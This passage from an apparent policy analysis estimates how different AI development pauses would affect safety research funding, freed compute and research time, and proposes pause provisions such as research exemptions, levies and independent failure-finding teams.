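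A 10 percent fall in company value therefore cuts safety funding by about 5 percent. The next table compares the fall in safety funding with the fall in capabilities spending. In the same estimate, total capabilities spending was $68 billion a year, counting only the research compute of three leading developers. The falls in company value and capabilities spending in the table are also assumptions, and the results are annual rates during the pause.

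| Kind of pause | Assumed fall in AI company value | Assumed fall in capabilities spending | Fall in safety funding | Safety share (8.7% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month cap on training runs | 15% | 5% | 8% ($0.5bn) | 8.5% |
| Two-year cap on training runs | 30% | 40% | 15% ($1.0bn) | 12% |
| Two-year infrastructure freeze | 30% | 10% | 15% ($1.0bn) | 8.2% |
| Two-year full stop | 60% | 90% | 31% ($2.0bn) | 40% |

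The two-year cap and the full stop cut capabilities spending by a larger percentage than safety funding. The six-month cap and the infrastructure freeze do the opposite. As a rule of thumb, safety funding falls by a larger percentage when the percentage fall in capabilities spending is less than about half the percentage fall in company value.

The six-month cap does badly because it could frighten investors without doing much to slow research. Developers could spend the time preparing for the next training run, as the critics of the 2023 letter expected. They would hardly reduce their research compute. But investors might not believe that the pause would end on time. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, gave examples of supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

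The result for the infrastructure freeze depends on the definition of capabilities spending. The $68 billion excludes data center construction, which is what a freeze stops. If it were included, a freeze would cut capabilities spending much more than spending on safety research. The table still indicates who gets to use the existing chips during the freeze, but it would be wrong to conclude that a freeze favors investment in capabilities.

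The least certain assumption is probably the developers' pass-through. If it is below about 0.2, capabilities spending falls by a larger percentage than safety spending in all four cases. Pass-through could be that low if developers protect safety budgets to preserve their reputation or because they expect to need the results. Safety would lose more under the two-year cap only if the developers' pass-through were above about 1.7, meaning that a 30 percent fall in company value led them to cut their safety compute by more than half. That would be an unusually severe cut for a program that costs so little compared with the rest of the company, though panicked managers might make it.

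The low estimates for safety funding give the same ranking with smaller gaps. In these estimates, developers provide $0.7 billion, philanthropists $0.3 billion and governments $0.1 billion. An infrastructure freeze would cut this total by 11 percent, almost the same as the 10 percent cut to capabilities spending.

A later pause could cut safety funding by a larger percentage. If new AI wealth had already added $2 billion a year to safety philanthropy, and donors still held all of that wealth in AI shares, a two-year cap would cut the larger total by about 19 percent instead of 15.

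### What happens to the freed compute?

The calculation so far assumes that developers never move compute from capabilities to safety. Under the two-year cap, developers could no longer use about $27 billion a year of research compute for capabilities, and safety research would lose about $1.0 billion. Developers could make up the whole loss by moving less than 4 percent of that compute to safety. Under the full stop, about 3 percent would be enough.

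Anthropic estimates that safety already gets about 6 percent of its research compute. If developers gave safety the same share of the freed compute, safety funding would rise under either policy, which is the best reason to think that a serious pause would increase safety research. Under the six-month cap or the infrastructure freeze, safety would need about 15 percent of the freed compute to make up the loss. Growing customer demand would make that much less likely under the freeze.

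Developers can use the freed compute for safety only while they keep paying for it. Existing contracts would probably keep them supplied for a year or two, but they could then let those contracts lapse. In a long pause, safety compute might rise at first and then decline as developers stopped paying for chips that brought in no revenue.

A badly written rule could also prevent the transfer altogether. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause could do this by requiring developers to use all their compute for outside customers. If AI companies lost 60 percent of their value, as assumed for the full stop, only about $1.5 billion of the $6.5 billion for safety would remain. Safety's share of spending would still rise to 100 percent because the three developers would spend nothing on capabilities, which makes that share a misleading measure of the policy's success.

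### Can less money pay for more safety?

Safety research could also make more progress with less money. Under the two-year cap, with no freed compute moved to safety, progress per dollar would have to rise by about 18 percent to make up for the lost funding. Under the full stop, it would have to rise by about 45 percent.

An experiment from April 2026 suggests that this is possible for some kinds of work. Anthropic had AI agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

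People still chose the problem and decided how to score the results, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. If agents can do the same for many other problems, the main constraint on this kind of research will be a shortage of researchers who can choose good problems and check the answers, rather than a shortage of compute. A pause could free some of these researchers from capabilities work, or make them spend time applying for approval.

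A pause also gives researchers more time before dangerous models arrive. Suppose dangerous models are two years away and safety spending stays at $6.5 billion a year. Without a pause, researchers will have spent $13 billion by then. A two-year cap would add two years of spending at $5.5 billion a year, raising the total to $24 billion even though annual spending would fall.

Developers would make up some of that time when the pause ended. Chips and methods would have improved in the meantime, so developers could make a sudden leap, an effect called compute overhang. If it brought dangerous models a year closer, researchers would still have spent $17.5 billion before those models arrived. The two-year cap would lose its whole advantage only if developers made up about 1.7 years.

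The six-month cap has much less room for error. It adds only about $3 billion, and that advantage would disappear if developers then made up about five and a half months, which they might well do because they could spend the whole pause preparing. Combining a cap with an infrastructure freeze would reduce the overhang, because developers would have fewer new chips when training resumed, but it would also make compute scarcer for safety research.

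Lifland thinks even doubling the time would probably be too little, while Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and no calculation of funding can settle that.

### How to write a pause that pays for safety

The table starts with the two-year cap and adds one provision at a time. It assumes that neither provision changes the value of AI companies or the amount of capabilities spending.

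| Version of the two-year cap | Safety funding a year | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | $6.5bn | 8.7% |
| Cap with no provision for safety | $5.5bn | 12% |
| Developers must put 10% of the freed compute into safety research | $8.2bn | 17% |
| Governments add $1.0bn a year for safety research | $6.5bn | 14% |

The first step should be an exemption from the pause that lets safety researchers use the most capable existing models and as much compute as they need for experiments that don't produce a stronger one. It would work best if the law listed whole categories of permitted research, such as interpretability on existing models, to avoid the case-by-case decisions that held up virus research after 2014. Riskier work, such as training a slightly stronger model to see whether a safety method still works on it, would need individual approval.

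Relabelling would be a danger here too. If developers reclassified a tenth of the freed compute as safety without changing how they used it, they would report the same $8.2 billion shown in the table. Safety funding would appear to have risen by about a quarter when it had actually fallen by 15 percent.

A stated condition for resuming would give developers a reason to fund research they could otherwise postpone. If a pause has only an end date, developers can wait and resume on that date regardless of what they have learned. Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Who decides probably matters most for the quality of the research, because developers who choose their own tests will choose ones they can pass.

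Researchers would have less to lose from reporting bad news if the regulator paid independent teams to look for failures and rewarded them for each one they found. Developers would supply the money but have no say in the projects. The regulator could also keep some tests secret and publish in advance only the kinds of danger they cover. But if nobody knew how to meet the condition for ending the pause, investors would treat the pause as permanent, and developers would have little reason to pay for research that couldn't end it.

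To replace lost safety funding under the two-year cap, governments would quickly have to add about $1.0 billion a year, five times what they spend now under the high estimates. A levy of 1.5 percent on the three developers' spending on capabilities compute could raise that amount, but it would raise less during the pause as that spending fell. Collecting the levy before the pause and keeping the money in government bonds would be safer. A one-year levy of about 3 percent would raise the $2 billion needed for both years.

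Public money would have another advantage if it paid for researchers who don't work for the developers. They wouldn't need a developer's permission to publish unfavorable results, and they wouldn't lose their jobs if AI shares fell. They would still need access to the developers' best models, so the law would have to guarantee that too.

A pause of a few months may frighten investors without slowing capabilities research, while one of many years could exhaust what researchers can learn from existing models and give developers time to cancel their compute contracts. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous and last only as long as the most careful countries could safely wait. Researchers would then have the most advanced models to study. But nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, and a government that tried to wait until just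 before then could easily act too late.

A compromise would be to pause for two years, then extend the pause a year at a time unless developers meet the published condition. Investors would know when the next decision was due, though not what it would be. Safety researchers would need more certainty, because grants that ended with each review would make it hard to hire people for long projects. Safety funding should therefore last several years even if the pause doesn't.
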